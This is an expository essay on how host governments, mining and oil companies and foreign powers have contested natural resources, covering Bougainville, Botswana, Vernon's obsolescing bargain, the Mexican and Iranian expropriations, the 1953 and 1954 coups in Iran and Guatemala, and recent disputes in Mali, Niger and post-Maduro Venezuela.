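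Compensation also caused disputes. A landowners' association negotiated an agreement with the company in 1980, but younger people complained that a few older leaders controlled the money. In 1987 Perpetua Serero and Francis Ona, a former mine employee, led a rival group that claimed to speak for the landowners. It demanded 10 billion kina, about twice the value of everything the mine ever produced.

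In November 1988 Ona's followers stole explosives and began blowing up the mine's power lines and buildings. The company stopped production on 15 May 1989. The government sent police and soldiers, who burned villages and drove more people to join the rebels, and the dispute over the mine became a war for independence. Government forces withdrew in 1990 and blockaded the island, cutting off medicine. Bougainvilleans also fought one another. Nobody counted the dead reliably, but some estimates are as high as 20,000, on an island of fewer than 200,000 people.

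In 1997 Papua New Guinea's government hired Sandline, a British mercenary company, to defeat the rebels on Bougainville and retake the Panguna mine. The country's army objected and arrested the mercenaries, and the prime minister had to step aside. A ceasefire followed in 1998 and a peace agreement in 2001.

Pollution from the mine contributed to the war, and *Tactics of dispossession* (Frederiksen and Himley, 2019) describes it as the trigger, but Bougainvilleans had already tried to secede in 1975, before most of the waste had reached the rivers. Many felt closer to the neighbouring Solomon Islands than to the rest of Papua New Guinea, and the division of the mine's money gave them another reason to leave. Ross finds a similar pattern with oil, which is more likely to set off violent conflict when it lies in the territory of a marginalised ethnic group.

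Frederiksen and Himley borrow from earlier research a distinction between property, the right to benefit from something, and access, the ability to do so. The company still had its legal title after 1989, but for years it could not safely send its own staff to the pit. Anglo-Persian had dealt with a similar problem by paying the Bakhtiari khans. That would have been harder on Bougainville, where many clans held the land and no chief could consent for all of them.

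The Bougainville government's 2015 mining act gave customary landowners ownership of the minerals on their land and the right to veto mining there. Rio Tinto gave up its shares in 2016 and said it had no obligation to clean up, since it had followed the laws of the time. In 2020, 156 residents filed a complaint with the Australian body that handles grievances against multinational companies, and the next year Rio Tinto agreed to pay for an independent study of the damage. The first results, published in December 2024, found that unstable structures, flooding and contamination still endangered people near the mine and downstream. Rio Tinto accepted the findings and entered talks on a remedy, but at that point it had not promised to pay for a full clean-up.

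The mine has produced no copper since 1989, but many of the island's leaders now want to reopen it. About 98 percent of voters chose independence in a non-binding referendum in 2019, and a new state would need income. In 2024 the Bougainville government renewed the exploration licence of the mine's old operating company for five years. The same year, thousands of residents joined a class action against that company and Rio Tinto. The island's president opposed the lawsuit, partly for fear that it would scare off investors. A government that depended on Panguna would face some of the choices Papua New Guinea's government once faced, although landowners now have a legal right to refuse mining.

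Panguna is an extreme case, and people harmed by a nearby mine usually can't shut it down. Coal mining in India displaced at least one million people between 1950 and 1995, according to an estimate cited by Frederiksen and Himley, but production suffered far less than at Panguna. Conflicts are still common. Of the 130 social and environmental disputes that Peru's ombudsman recorded in July 2017, 101 concerned mining or oil and gas. Yet the industry keeps expanding, and Frederiksen and Himley argue that companies keep order largely through persuasion and negotiation, and use force less than their reputation suggests.

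Concessions do not always harm the people living near them. *The Anthropology of Extraction*, a review of fieldwork on mining and oil, reports the sceptics' view that local people, especially the poor, mostly lose. United Fruit's former land in Costa Rica is an exception, though few people lived there before the company came.

### Botswana's diamonds

Botswana was among the poorest countries in the world when it became independent from Britain in 1966, with only about 12 kilometres of paved road. The diamond company De Beers found a large deposit there the following year. Over the next three decades the economy grew by about 9 percent a year on average, one of the fastest rates anywhere. The government used much of its diamond income to build roads, schools and clinics, and it held regular multiparty elections. In *Natural Resources*, van der Ploeg (2011) names Botswana and Norway as successful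 resource-rich economies and asks why others with immense natural wealth have done so badly.

Part of the answer may be whether working political institutions existed before the resource money arrived. Botswana had an elected government before it had diamond money, and its chiefs had long discussed public business in open assemblies where ordinary men could criticise them. Norway also had a capable state and a fairly rich population before its oil arrived. *Is there a fiscal resource curse?* argues that whether resource income weakens a state's ability to tax depends partly on whether political institutions can limit executive power. The Brazilian results suggest something similar for elections.

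This is less encouraging for countries that start without such institutions, because windfalls can damage the institutions meant to manage them. In a Brazilian study that Ross describes, a 10 percent rise in windfall-like transfers to a municipality was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that federal auditors found. A host government therefore can't count on getting better at managing the money as more arrives.

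Botswana also settled who owned its minerals before a dispute like Bougainville's could develop. Its first president, Seretse Khama, persuaded the tribes to transfer their mineral rights to the state in 1967. The first big mine was in the territory of Khama's people, the Bangwato, so they gave up the most. The government later raised its stake in the diamond company to 50 percent and, with taxes and royalties, took most of the profit. It spent much of this money on services throughout the country, so regions without diamonds had less reason to resent those that had them.

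Botswana did not avoid either problem entirely. Income remained very unequal. From 1997 the government moved San people out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, which contains a diamond deposit, though it denied that diamonds were the reason. In 2006 the High Court ruled that the government had unlawfully deprived them of their land. The same party won every election for 58 years, until voters removed it in 2024 after a slump in the diamond market squeezed public finances. Diamond income may have helped the party stay in office, as the rentier argument would predict, but the party gave up power after it lost the election.

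## Why host governments could rewrite or cancel concessions

Botswana got most of its diamond profits by renegotiating with De Beers after the first mine had opened. Many other host governments improved their terms in the same way, and some took over the whole business. The economist Raymond Vernon gave the standard explanation, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A firm loses power over a host government once it has invested capital that it can't withdraw.

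Before a firm drills, nobody knows how much oil there is, and the firm can still take its money to another country, so a government that wants the investment has to offer a low royalty and a long contract. Then the firm builds wells, railways and a refinery that it can't take away. It will now keep operating for a much smaller profit than it first demanded, because closing down would recover almost nothing. By then the risk that justified the original terms has passed and local people have learned something about the business, so the government asks for better terms and usually gets them.

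### The host's choice in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a field costs 400 to develop and then earns 100 a year after running costs. Every year the host government can either take its royalty or seize the field. If it seizes the field, the firm withdraws its staff and organises a boycott. The field then earns nothing for two years and 60 a year after that, under less experienced managers. Both sides value money due next year at 90 percent of the same money today, so a permanent income of 1 a year, starting now, is worth 10.

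| Host's choice | Calculation | Value to the host today |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the contract, royalty of 16 a year | 16 × 10 | 160 |
| Keep the contract, royalty of 50 a year | 50 × 10 | 500 |
| Seize the field | 60 × 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 486 |

Seizure is worth as much to the host as a royalty of 48.6 a year. Before it spends the 400, the firm would accept a royalty of up to 60, since the remaining 40 a year would just repay its investment. A royalty between 48.6 and 60 would therefore attract the firm and give the host a reason not to seize its operation. At a royalty of 16, the firm makes far more money until the host reconsiders the terms.

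The range of royalties that would both attract a firm and deter a seizure closes as the host learns to run the business. If the host could earn 80 a year after the boycott, only a royalty of at least 64.8 would deter a seizure, and no firm would invest at that rate. A host that could earn less than about 20 a year on its own would accept a royalty of 16. Iran was roughly in this position in 1901, when it had no oil engineers and no tankers.

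Impatience here gives a host a reason to keep the contract, because the boycott comes first and the gains from breaking the contract come later. A host that values next year's money at only half of today's would keep the contract even at 16. In Olson's theory, by contrast, a ruler who expected to lose power soon took whatever he could. That prediction holds here if there is something to sell at once, such as gold in a strongroom.

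A firm rarely knows how much a seizure would harm a particular government. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, a study of 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries, concludes that even the best possible contracts will therefore sometimes end in expropriation. Paying a royalty high enough to deter every government would be too expensive, so the firm accepts some risk.

### Mexico's expropriation of 1938

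On 18 March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated nearly all the foreign oil companies in Mexico. *The Empire Struck Back* (Maurer 2011) calls this the first large non-Communist expropriation of foreign-owned natural resources. The expropriation looks like a clear example of the obsolescing bargain, since the companies had sunk their capital and the 1917 constitution had already claimed the oil for the nation.

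But much of that capital was no longer very valuable. Salt water had invaded the older fields, and output fell every year from 1921 to 1933. The main new discovery was Poza Rica, which belonged to the British-owned El Águila. Although companies couldn't move their existing wells, they could drill new ones elsewhere, and the industry had already shifted much of its effort to Venezuela, where output rose from 900 barrels a day in 1918 to 289,000 in 1928, according to *Iran, Global Oil, and the United States, 1901–1947*.

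The expropriation grew out of a labour dispute. In 1936 the oil workers' union demanded higher pay and control over almost all hiring. A government commission decided that the companies could afford an extra $7.3 million a year. The companies reported total profits of $3.7 million for 1936, while the government put the figure at $15.4 million. The Supreme Court upheld the pay award in March 1938, the companies refused to comply, and workers began seizing loading terminals. *The Empire Struck Back* argues that the American companies were gambling, because they had little to lose in Mexico and wanted to discourage unions and governments in more valuable places such as Venezuela.

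The companies then tried to stop Mexico from selling the oil. Courts in the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands refused to help them, and middlemen arranged to barter oil with Germany and Italy. Exports still fell by half, and Nazi Germany became the main customer, according to *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Pemex, the new state company, survived largely because domestic demand was growing fast.

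Washington accepted Mexico's right to expropriate but insisted on compensation. Historians differ over how hard it pushed. In Maurer's account, Secretary of State Cordell Hull persuaded the Treasury to suspend its purchases of Mexican silver, which had supplied 24 percent of the Mexican government's revenue in 1936, twice as much as oil taxes. The State Department's Office of the Historian says Treasury opposition forced Hull to back down. In 1942 Mexico agreed to pay the American firms roughly $29 million, and in 1947 it settled with the British for about $130 million, including later payments.

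These terms were generous. Allowing for inflation and delay, *The Empire Struck Back* values El Águila's settlement at $43.6 million in 1938, more than three times the company's stock market value in 1936. Investors' fear of expropriation may already have lowered the share price, which would exaggerate the difference, but it is hard to call the settlement confiscation. Mexico gained little at first. Excluding petrol taxes, the government's real oil revenue exceeded its earlier level in only one of the next eight years, and by 1944 oil workers' real pay was about the same as in 1937.

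### Iran cancels a concession and signs a longer one

When Iran first tried to change the terms of the D'Arcy concession, Reza Shah's court minister, Abdolhossein Teymurtash, told Anglo-Persian that the government wanted to revise it, not abolish it. John Cadman, the company's chairman, had been warning since the 1920s that the old way of dealing with Iran was out of date, but the talks dragged on.

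Iran's royalty was a share of the company's profits, so it fell when the Depression reduced them. Encyclopaedia Iranica gives the royalty for 1931 as £366,782, while *Iran, Global Oil, and the United States, 1901–1947* gives £306,872. The company paid nearly £1,000,000 in British income tax for the same year. The drop in the royalty led the shah to cancel the concession in November 1932, and his government accused the company of shrinking the royalty through extravagant spending.

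Britain sent more warships to the Persian Gulf and took the dispute to the League of Nations. Cadman settled it in person with the shah in April 1933, on terms that the company's legal adviser called the best concession he had ever seen. The company gave up 80 percent of its concession area and guaranteed Iran at least £750,000 a year, and its payments for 1933 came to more than £4 million. In return, it chose which fifth of the area to keep, had the concession's end date moved from 1961 to 1993, and got a promise that Iran would not annul the agreement by legislation.

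The shah had shown that he could threaten the company's profits, but Iran still could not run the oilfields or sell the oil without the company. He also wanted money soon, and the company was happy to give him some in exchange for 32 more years on its concession. The new royalty of four shillings a ton protected Iran when profits collapsed but left most of the gain with the company when profits rose.

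### Accounts, housing and the nationalisation of 1951

Profits rose a great deal. Between 1933 and 1948 the company, renamed Anglo-Iranian in 1935, made £115 million in net profits and paid the British government £118 million in taxes, while Iran received £69 million. *The Oil Issue in Iran* (Painter and Brew, 2023) attributes much of the tax bill to steep wartime increases. Iranians could reasonably object that the British treasury earned more from their oil than they did, even before counting the dividends it received as majority shareholder.

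Conditions at Abadan made the accounts easier to believe. British staff had swimming pools, tennis courts and a cinema, but in 1950 about 80 percent of Anglo-Iranian's unskilled workers had no company housing. Many lived in slums and paid high rents to private landlords. Employees demonstrated for better pay and housing in 1945, and several large strikes followed in 1946, one of which became a riot. The company needed many workers, as United Fruit did in Costa Rica, but did far less to house them.

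In 1949 Iran's finance minister asked the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company for half the profits, the share Venezuela had obtained the year before. An equal split would have cost Anglo-Iranian more than an American company, because American companies, unlike British ones, could subtract foreign taxes from their tax bill at home. Anglo-Iranian instead offered to raise the royalty from four to six shillings a ton, which would have increased its payments for 1948 and 1949 from £22.7 million to £41.6 million but left the 1933 concession otherwise almost unchanged. The shah needed the money and made his minister sign, but nationalists in the Majlis, the Iranian parliament, prevented a vote.

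At the end of 1950 Aramco, the American-owned company that produced Saudi Arabia's oil, agreed to split its profits equally with the Saudi government. The British offer now looked poor, and by the time Anglo-Iranian was willing to improve it, the campaign for nationalisation had too much support to be stopped. The Majlis passed a nationalisation bill in March 1951. Its leading advocate, Mohammad Mosaddeq, became prime minister the next month, and the shah signed the law on 1 May.

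Iran's 1933 promise not to legislate was little help. Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in July 1952 that it had no jurisdiction because the concession was a contract between Iran and a company, not a treaty between Iran and Britain.

### How the boycott worked, 1951–53

Iran tried to keep the company's customers. The text of the nationalisation law in *Some Documents on the Nationalization of the Oil Industry in Iran* allowed existing buyers to keep buying oil at world prices. It also provided for students to train abroad each year so that Iranians could gradually replace the foreign technicians.

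Iran first ran into difficulty at the jetties, where it required tanker captains to sign receipts in the name of its new national oil company, and they refused. The ships left Abadan empty, and crude from the wells began to fill the refinery's storage tanks, Hecox reported from the town in *115 Degrees in the Shade*. The wells were of little use to Iran without somewhere to put the oil.

The British technicians refused to work for the national company, and on 26 September 1951 Mosaddeq's government ordered them out. British ministers had considered holding Abadan by force, but the United States would not support it. The last staff sailed on 3 October, leaving behind what the official history *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51* calls the greatest single British investment overseas.

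The major oil companies controlled most of the world's tankers and could pump more oil elsewhere. They joined the boycott of Iranian oil partly because they feared for their own concessions. Anglo-Iranian raised output at its refineries in Europe, Australia and other parts of the Middle East (Norouzi 2025, *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*). Washington also helped redirect supplies. Iran had been the world's fourth-largest producer in 1950, but its exports had fallen to zero by September 1951, and the oil market had recovered by early 1952 (Brew 2019, *The Collapse Narrative*). Many Western observers blamed the shutdown on Iranian incompetence, but *The Mosaddeq Challenge* (Brew 2022) describes this explanation as a myth that hid the companies' use of market power.

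The British government helped to block Iran's oil sales. In 1952 British forces made the *Rose Mary*, a tanker carrying Iranian oil, enter port in the British colony of Aden, where a court awarded the cargo to Anglo-Iranian. Italian and Japanese courts later let buyers keep their oil, but these sales were small compared with what Iran had lost. Mexico had been able to sell its oil at home and to Germany, but Iran produced far more than it could use and had no buyer of comparable size outside the companies' reach.

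Armed guards could have protected the wells at Masjed Soleyman from thieves, but they could not have stopped parliament from passing a law to take them over. The company's control of shipping and sales did not prevent the takeover either, though it deprived the government of most of the wells' value. The company had provided some 60 percent of Iran's foreign exchange and, by the American embassy's estimate, about 40 percent of its budget.

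Even so, the boycott did not make Mosaddeq give in. His government cut imports, encouraged non-oil exports and increased the money in circulation by 20 percent. Farming made up about 80 percent of the economy, and the harvests were good. Brew thinks Iran might have managed without oil if Mosaddeq had stayed politically secure, but a coup backed by the United States and Britain removed him in August 1953. Anglo-Iranian returned with only a 40 percent share of the new consortium that ran the industry.

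### Aramco and the takeovers of the 1970s

Saudi Arabia acquired Aramco without facing a boycott. It bought 25 percent of the company's Saudi operations in 1973, raised its share to 60 percent in 1974 and completed the purchase in 1980, paying compensation based on the assets' book value. The four American owners kept supplying technical staff for a fee and marketing much of the oil. In the invented example, the field would still earn 100 a year after such a takeover, so the host could pay the firm something and still do better than by seizing the field.

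Algeria, Libya and Iraq were more confrontational, and Kuwait and Venezuela took over their industries by the mid-1970s. No Western army invaded to reverse these takeovers. Anglo-Iranian had earlier prevailed against Iran alone, when other producers had oil to spare. By the early 1970s there was little spare capacity outside the Middle East, so the companies could not easily replace a large producer, and more buyers were willing to deal directly with governments. After Iraq nationalised its main foreign oil company in 1972, it sold oil to France, got help from the Soviet Union, and reached a settlement the following year.

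Oil accounted for only part of a much larger wave of expropriations. In *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, Hajzler (2011) compiles counts of expropriation "acts". Each act covers all the foreign firms that a government forced out of one industry in one year, so it can involve one company or a dozen.

| Period | Expropriation acts | Acts per year | Share in mining and oil |
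|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 136 | 13.6 | 28% |
| 1970–79 | 423 | 42.3 | 32% |
| 1980–89 | 17 | 1.7 | 18% |
| 1990–99 | 22 | 2.2 | 32% |
| 2000–06 | 27 | 3.9 | 37% |

Some of these takeovers were almost friendly. In August 1969 Zambia's president invited the foreign copper companies to sell the state 51 percent of their shares. Minor recounts in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity* that company officials had discussed a similar hypothetical scheme at the Zambian Economics Club the previous December. They asked technical questions but did not object.

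### How well the thesis has lasted

Vernon's thesis explains the seizures of the 1960s and 1970s well, especially in oil and copper, where firms had sunk large sums and governments could hire people who knew how to run the equipment. It fits factories less well, which, as Frieden argued, are less worth seizing. It also explains little about timing, since governments can wait decades before seizing an investment.

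Hajzler finds that governments are more likely to expropriate mines and oilfields when mineral prices are high. Under a royalty based on output or sales, most of the extra profit goes to the firm, so the host has more to gain by taking over. Yet Iran cancelled its concession in a slump, and Mexico seized a declining industry. Minor studied 50 developing countries between 1968 and 1976 and found that political violence explained almost none of the difference in how much they expropriated. Unstable export earnings were a better predictor. Both patterns could hold, since governments have more to gain from expropriation in a boom but are more desperate in a slump.

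The number of expropriations fell sharply after 1980, partly because governments had already taken many of the obvious targets. Many governments also now needed foreign money. Minor (1994) points to new legal protection for investors and to the sale of state companies as well. A government that wants new investment returns to the weak bargaining position that Vernon describes at the start of a concession. Bolivia expropriated Standard Oil in 1937, granted concessions to Gulf Oil in the 1960s, took them back in 1969, and later let foreign firms in again before nationalising once more in 2006. Venezuela nationalised its oil in 1976, offered some foreign companies royalties as low as 1 percent in the 1990s, and later seized several of their projects.

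Investors kept returning despite the risk of expropriation. Hajzler argues that a risky government can make the investment worthwhile by selling its mineral rights cheaply. This fits the finding that natural resources attracted about 35 percent of foreign investment in countries that had recently expropriated, compared with 16 percent in those that had not. Low royalties may therefore be a sign that both sides expect the contract to break down, and they also give the next government a grievance.

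Arbitration treaties have made seizure more expensive for governments. Anglo-Iranian had no treaty under which it could sue Iran itself, but thousands of later investment treaties let foreign firms take governments to international tribunals, which can award damages enforceable against state property abroad. These awards can be hard to collect. A tribunal awarded ConocoPhillips more than $8 billion against Venezuela in 2019, but by 2025 the company had recovered only a small part of it.

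Difficult technology also protects firms. Deep-water oil and gas projects need specialised equipment and repeated investment, so a government that seizes a platform may soon have to ask the same few companies for help. The firm therefore keeps some of the leverage it had before it invested. A firm running an old open-pit mine has much less protection, because the state can often hire contractors to keep the mine going.

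Recent mining disputes suggest that the obsolescing bargain still matters, though hosts want more than money. In November 2023, after weeks of protests, Panama's Supreme Court struck down the contract for Cobre Panamá, a copper mine that produced about 5 percent of the country's national income. The mine closed, and in 2025 its Canadian owner, First Quantum, suspended its arbitration claims to open talks. Vernon's theory does not explain this case well, because the government lost revenue and many protesters wanted the mine shut rather than a better royalty.

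Mali fits the theory closely. Its military government passed a mining code in 2023 that let the state take larger stakes in mines, and it demanded more money from the Canadian company Barrick. It detained four of Barrick's employees and, in January 2025, flew about three tonnes of gold out of the Loulo-Gounkoto mine by helicopter. Barrick stopped production and went to arbitration, and a Malian court put the mine under an outside administrator. The gold price rose by more than half that year, which made a closed mine expensive for both sides. Barrick and the government settled in November. The company got the mine and its employees back, dropped its claims, and reportedly agreed to pay about $430 million and accept the new code.

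Niger went further and, like Mosaddeq, had trouble selling what it had nationalised. In June 2025 it nationalised Somaïr, a uranium mine majority-owned by the French company Orano. In September a tribunal ordered it not to sell the disputed uranium, but the government announced that it would sell on the open market, and in late November a convoy took about 1,000 tonnes from the mine. Niger is landlocked, and few countries are willing to handle contested uranium. In January 2026 the shipment was still at the airport in the capital.

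## Changing a government to keep access to resources: Iran, Guatemala and Venezuela

When the oil boycott failed to make Mosaddeq give in, Britain could still help install a new leader in Tehran who would sign a new contract. Replacing a leader can cost much less than governing the country directly, but it works only if the new leader can stay in office and continues to want what his sponsors want.

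### How Britain and the United States removed Mosaddeq

Mosaddeq broke off relations with Britain in October 1952, so British intelligence officers lost their embassy and needed American help. One of them, Christopher Woodhouse, took a plan to Washington that November. Woodhouse later wrote that he had decided to stress the communist threat rather than the oil, so that the Americans would not suspect Britain of using them to recover its property. The outgoing Truman administration still preferred a settlement. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, was more willing to act, especially after Mosaddeq rejected a final joint offer in March.

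On 4 April Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, approved $1 million to bring down Mosaddeq. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, approved the joint plan in early July, and Eisenhower approved it on 11 July. By then several of Mosaddeq's allies had deserted him. In August he dissolved parliament after a referendum with separate polling places for yes and no votes, which helped his opponents call him a dictator.

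The plan depended on the shah, who could make the coup look legal by dismissing Mosaddeq and appointing a general, Fazlollah Zahedi, in his place. The shah hesitated for weeks before signing the decrees. On the night of 15 August, Mosaddeq's guards arrested the officer who delivered the dismissal. The shah fled abroad, and CIA headquarters told its team to give up. But on 19 August crowds gathered against Mosaddeq, and army units with tanks joined them. By evening Zahedi held Tehran, and perhaps two or three hundred people had died.

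Historians still disagree about how much of that day the CIA arranged. Its agents had paid for crowds and hostile newspaper articles, but Iranian clerics and officers had their own reasons to turn on Mosaddeq. The CIA could hardly have overthrown him with a million dollars without their help. Within weeks the United States gave Zahedi's government $45 million in emergency aid.

### How the 1954 consortium divided the oil

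Anglo-Iranian could not get its old concession back, because no Iranian government could have survived agreeing to that. The American and British governments instead put together a consortium of eight companies, and Iran ratified an agreement with it in October 1954.

| Member | Share |
|---|---|
| Anglo-Iranian, soon renamed British Petroleum | 40% |
| Five American companies, with 8% each | 40% |
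| Royal Dutch Shell | 14% |
| Compagnie Française des Pétroles | 6% |

The American companies had been reluctant to join. They already had plenty of cheap oil in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, and the Justice Department was suing them as members of an international cartel. The State Department had to persuade them, and the attorney general assured them that joining would not break antitrust law.

Iran kept formal ownership of its oil, but the consortium had the right to run the main fields and the Abadan refinery for 25 years, with options to extend. The consortium split the profits equally with the government, but Iran had no seat on its board and no right to inspect its accounts. The members also secretly agreed on a formula that limited how much oil they would take from Iran. Iran promised Anglo-Iranian £25 million in compensation, and the other members agreed to pay the company about $600 million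 over time for their shares.

The coup therefore restored foreign control of production, but not on the old terms. Iran got the equal split that its finance minister had asked for in 1949, and Anglo-Iranian lost more than half of the business. The company would probably have done better by accepting the minister's terms then.

### United Fruit and the Guatemalan land reform

United Fruit was the largest private landowner in Guatemala, with about 550,000 acres. It left roughly 85 percent uncultivated, partly as a reserve in case disease ruined its plantations. It also controlled the railway to the Caribbean and the port at its end, so other exporters depended on the company.

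In June 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz signed a law that let the government take uncultivated land from estates larger than 223 acres and give it to peasants. About 100,000 families received land over the next two years. The government paid the owners in 25-year bonds at 3 percent interest and valued the land at the amount they had declared for tax.

United Fruit had declared a very low value for its land. For the first 210,000 acres or so, the government offered about $627,000 in bonds, or $2.99 an acre. In April 1954 the State Department demanded $15.9 million on the company's behalf, about 25 times as much. The offer was fair in the sense that the company had chosen the valuation and paid less tax because of it. But these were 25-year bonds paying 3 percent a year, so they would be worth less than half their face value to an investor who could earn 8 percent elsewhere.

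By then Eisenhower had approved a coup. The CIA received a budget of about $3 million in 1953 and chose an exiled colonel, Carlos Castillo Armas, to lead the coup. He crossed the border from Honduras in June 1954 with a few hundred men, who achieved little militarily. But CIA pilots attacked towns, and a CIA radio station reported rebel advances that had not happened. Guatemala's officers feared that the US Marines would intervene if the army defeated the rebels, so they refused to fight. Árbenz resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas gave United Fruit its land back and evicted most of the peasants who had received land under the reform.

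### Company interests or anti-communism

Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, in *Bitter Fruit* (1982), give United Fruit a major role in the Guatemalan coup. The company ran a long publicity campaign to convince Americans that Guatemala was turning communist, and it had connections in the administration. Allen Dulles and his brother John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had both worked at a law firm that represented it.

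Piero Gleijeses argues in *Shattered Hope* (1991) that Washington would have acted against Árbenz in Guatemala even without American banana interests there. Árbenz was close to the country's communists, who helped design and carry out the land reform. They held only four seats in Congress and none in the cabinet. Their leader, José Manuel Fortuny, later said that the Americans would have overthrown them even if Guatemala had grown no bananas.

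Washington's treatment of United Fruit supports Gleijeses's view that the administration was not acting mainly for the company. On 2 July 1954, five days after Árbenz resigned, the Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, and in 1958 the company had to agree to give up part of its business. In Iran, American oil companies were reluctant to enter the country, which also counts against a simple account in which they wanted the coup.

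Even so, companies could influence what officials feared. United Fruit supplied much of what Americans heard about Guatemala, and officials treated the seizure of its land as a sign of communism. Woodhouse had also presented an oil dispute as a communist threat. A company or ally that wants help has reason to describe its problem as a threat to national security, so we should expect to find a lot of anti-communist reasoning in the archives whichever explanation is right.

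A government that seized American property but that Washington trusted, or a communist one that left American property alone, would be a good test of whether Washington acted to protect property or to oppose communism. Bolivia is sometimes offered as such a test, but it fits both explanations. Its revolutionary government nationalised the largest tin mines in 1952 and soon received American aid, but Americans owned only a small part of the mines, and Washington regarded the government's leaders as anti-communist.

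### Share prices after secret decisions

In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011), Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu asked whether investors had known that a coup was coming and thought it would help the companies, rather than why officials had acted.

They looked for countries where the CIA had planned to overthrow a government that had nationalised the property of a publicly traded company, and where declassified documents gave the dates of the secret decisions. Their cases included Iran, Guatemala, Cuba and Chile. For the days after each authorisation, they measured the company's abnormal return, which is the change in its share price beyond what movements in the wider market would predict. They gave more weight to companies that had lost a larger share of their assets, since those had the most to regain.

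The share price of a company whose assets had all been nationalised would have risen about 9 percent in the four days after a coup was authorised, and more than 13 percent over sixteen days. Few companies had lost that much. By the same estimate, the share price of a company with a tenth of its assets nationalised would have risen about 0.9 percent in the first four days. The authorisations accounted for more of the total rise than the coups did, presumably because investors had already bought shares by the time the public found out.

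The Cuban operations had no such effect. Newspapers had reported on them widely and the planning was poor, so traders had little secret information to use and less reason to expect success. This makes it less likely that the method itself produced the result elsewhere. The study's main weakness is the small number of coups and companies. The economists designed two statistical tests that do not need large samples, but a few unusual days could still affect the results.

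The study provides good evidence that someone with access to top-secret plans traded on them or talked to people who did. It also shows that investors expected the companies to gain substantially from coups. It does not establish that Washington acted to benefit the companies, because a coup carried out to remove communists would also have raised United Fruit's share price.

### How investors drew in a reluctant government

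Maurer, whose work on Mexico found that expropriated oil companies did surprisingly well, argues in *The Empire Trap* (2013) that American presidents from the 1890s onwards seldom wanted to defend investors abroad but found it hard to refuse. A few investors had a great deal at stake and lobbied hard, while each taxpayer paid very little. The first steps to protect investors cost little. Once the US government had helped some investors, others expected the same, and more of them invested in places where they would need help.

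In the Dominican Republic, European creditors threatened to collect unpaid debts by force. Theodore Roosevelt said privately that he had no desire to annex the country. In 1905 he put an American in charge of its customs houses. This official gave 45 percent of the revenue to the Dominican government and reserved the rest mainly for foreign creditors. The arrangement paid the creditors but did not make Dominican politics stable. In 1916 U.S. Marines occupied the country and stayed for eight years.

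Washington later relied more on economic pressure. A 1962 law, the Hickenlooper Amendment, required the president to cut off aid to countries that took American property without taking steps to pay for it, and the next year Ceylon lost its aid in a dispute over petrol stations and storage tanks. According to Maurer, the pressure usually worked, and most expropriated investors received the market value of their property or more. But it settled disputes one at a time and did not give the host countries courts and laws that would have protected investors without American help. He thinks presidents escaped the trap of intervening for investors only when they could use international arbitration as an excuse to send them elsewhere.

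The theory fits Guatemala better than Iran, where the property was British and the American companies held back. Comparing the cost of an intervention with the cost of ruling can also be misleading, since the early steps may cost little only because they don't include the later ones.

### Venezuela after Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges, but left almost everyone else in his government in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration backed Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president and oil minister, although the State Department had called Edmundo González the rightful winner of the 2024 election. President Trump reportedly warned Rodríguez that she would suffer a worse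 fate than Maduro's if she did not cooperate.

Washington removed one man and kept the army, the police and the state oil company, which makes sense if the aim was to keep the country running. The chaos that some observers had predicted did not follow. By contrast, when Britain invaded Egypt in 1882, it destroyed the government it had hoped to work through.

In exchange, Washington lifted its sanctions on Rodríguez in April and supported Venezuela's return to the International Monetary Fund. She dismissed some of Maduro's loyalists and strengthened her own position. In early July she passed the constitution's 180-day limit for an acting president, and in August a Venezuelan human rights group still counted 382 political prisoners, according to the Congressional Research Service.

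The United States also took control of Venezuela's oil sales. Trading companies sell the oil on the open market, and the buyers pay into an account that the US Treasury manages. Under an executive order the money belongs to Venezuela, but the secretary of state tells the Treasury when to release it. According to Vigil's *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that Caracas had agreed to send the State Department monthly budget requests. Venezuela's central bank has to request the funds and justify their use, according to EFE's *El Gobierno de Trump gestionó 12.000 millones de dólares del petróleo* (2026). Caracas is not allowed to use them to pay Iran or China.

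One clear advantage of this custody for Venezuela is that the executive order stops creditors from seizing the oil money. The government and its oil company may owe as much as $240 billion.

### What happened to the $12 billion

On 12 November the State Department published a report by the accounting firm KPMG on the first nine months. Sales of oil, with small amounts of gold, other minerals and fertiliser, had brought in $12.26 billion (Lee and Goodman, *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela*, 2026). By the end of September the Treasury had released $12.11 billion, or 98.7 percent by the State Department's figures (The Rio Times, *US Returned US$12.1B of Venezuelan Oil Cash*, 2026). Another $168.6 million remained in the account.

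Most of the returned money went to commercial banks in Venezuela, which sold the dollars to businesses and individuals. These sales supported the currency and paid for imports. Only about $133 million went directly to goods and services for the government, including $8.7 million for vaccine debts and $5 million for a Miami law firm. The 98.7 percent figure is good evidence that Washington did not keep the money, but it does not show which Venezuelans benefited.

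Even if Washington returns all the money in the account, the oil may not have sold at a fair price. If a buyer paid $5 a barrel too little, the missing money would never have entered the account. KPMG's published report does not name the 20 companies that bought the oil and gold.

The total is also hard to reconcile with other figures. Vigil used tanker movements and oil prices to estimate that exports under American control were worth about $8 billion in the first four months, including $3.7 billion in April. Five more months at April's rate would have added over $18 billion. In July Trump reportedly said more than $13 billion had been collected, which exceeds KPMG's count up to September. These differences don't necessarily mean that anyone stole money, because Vigil estimated the value of exports rather than deposits, producers may have kept part of the proceeds, and some buyers may have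 paid late. Outsiders cannot check any of this because neither government has published the agreements.

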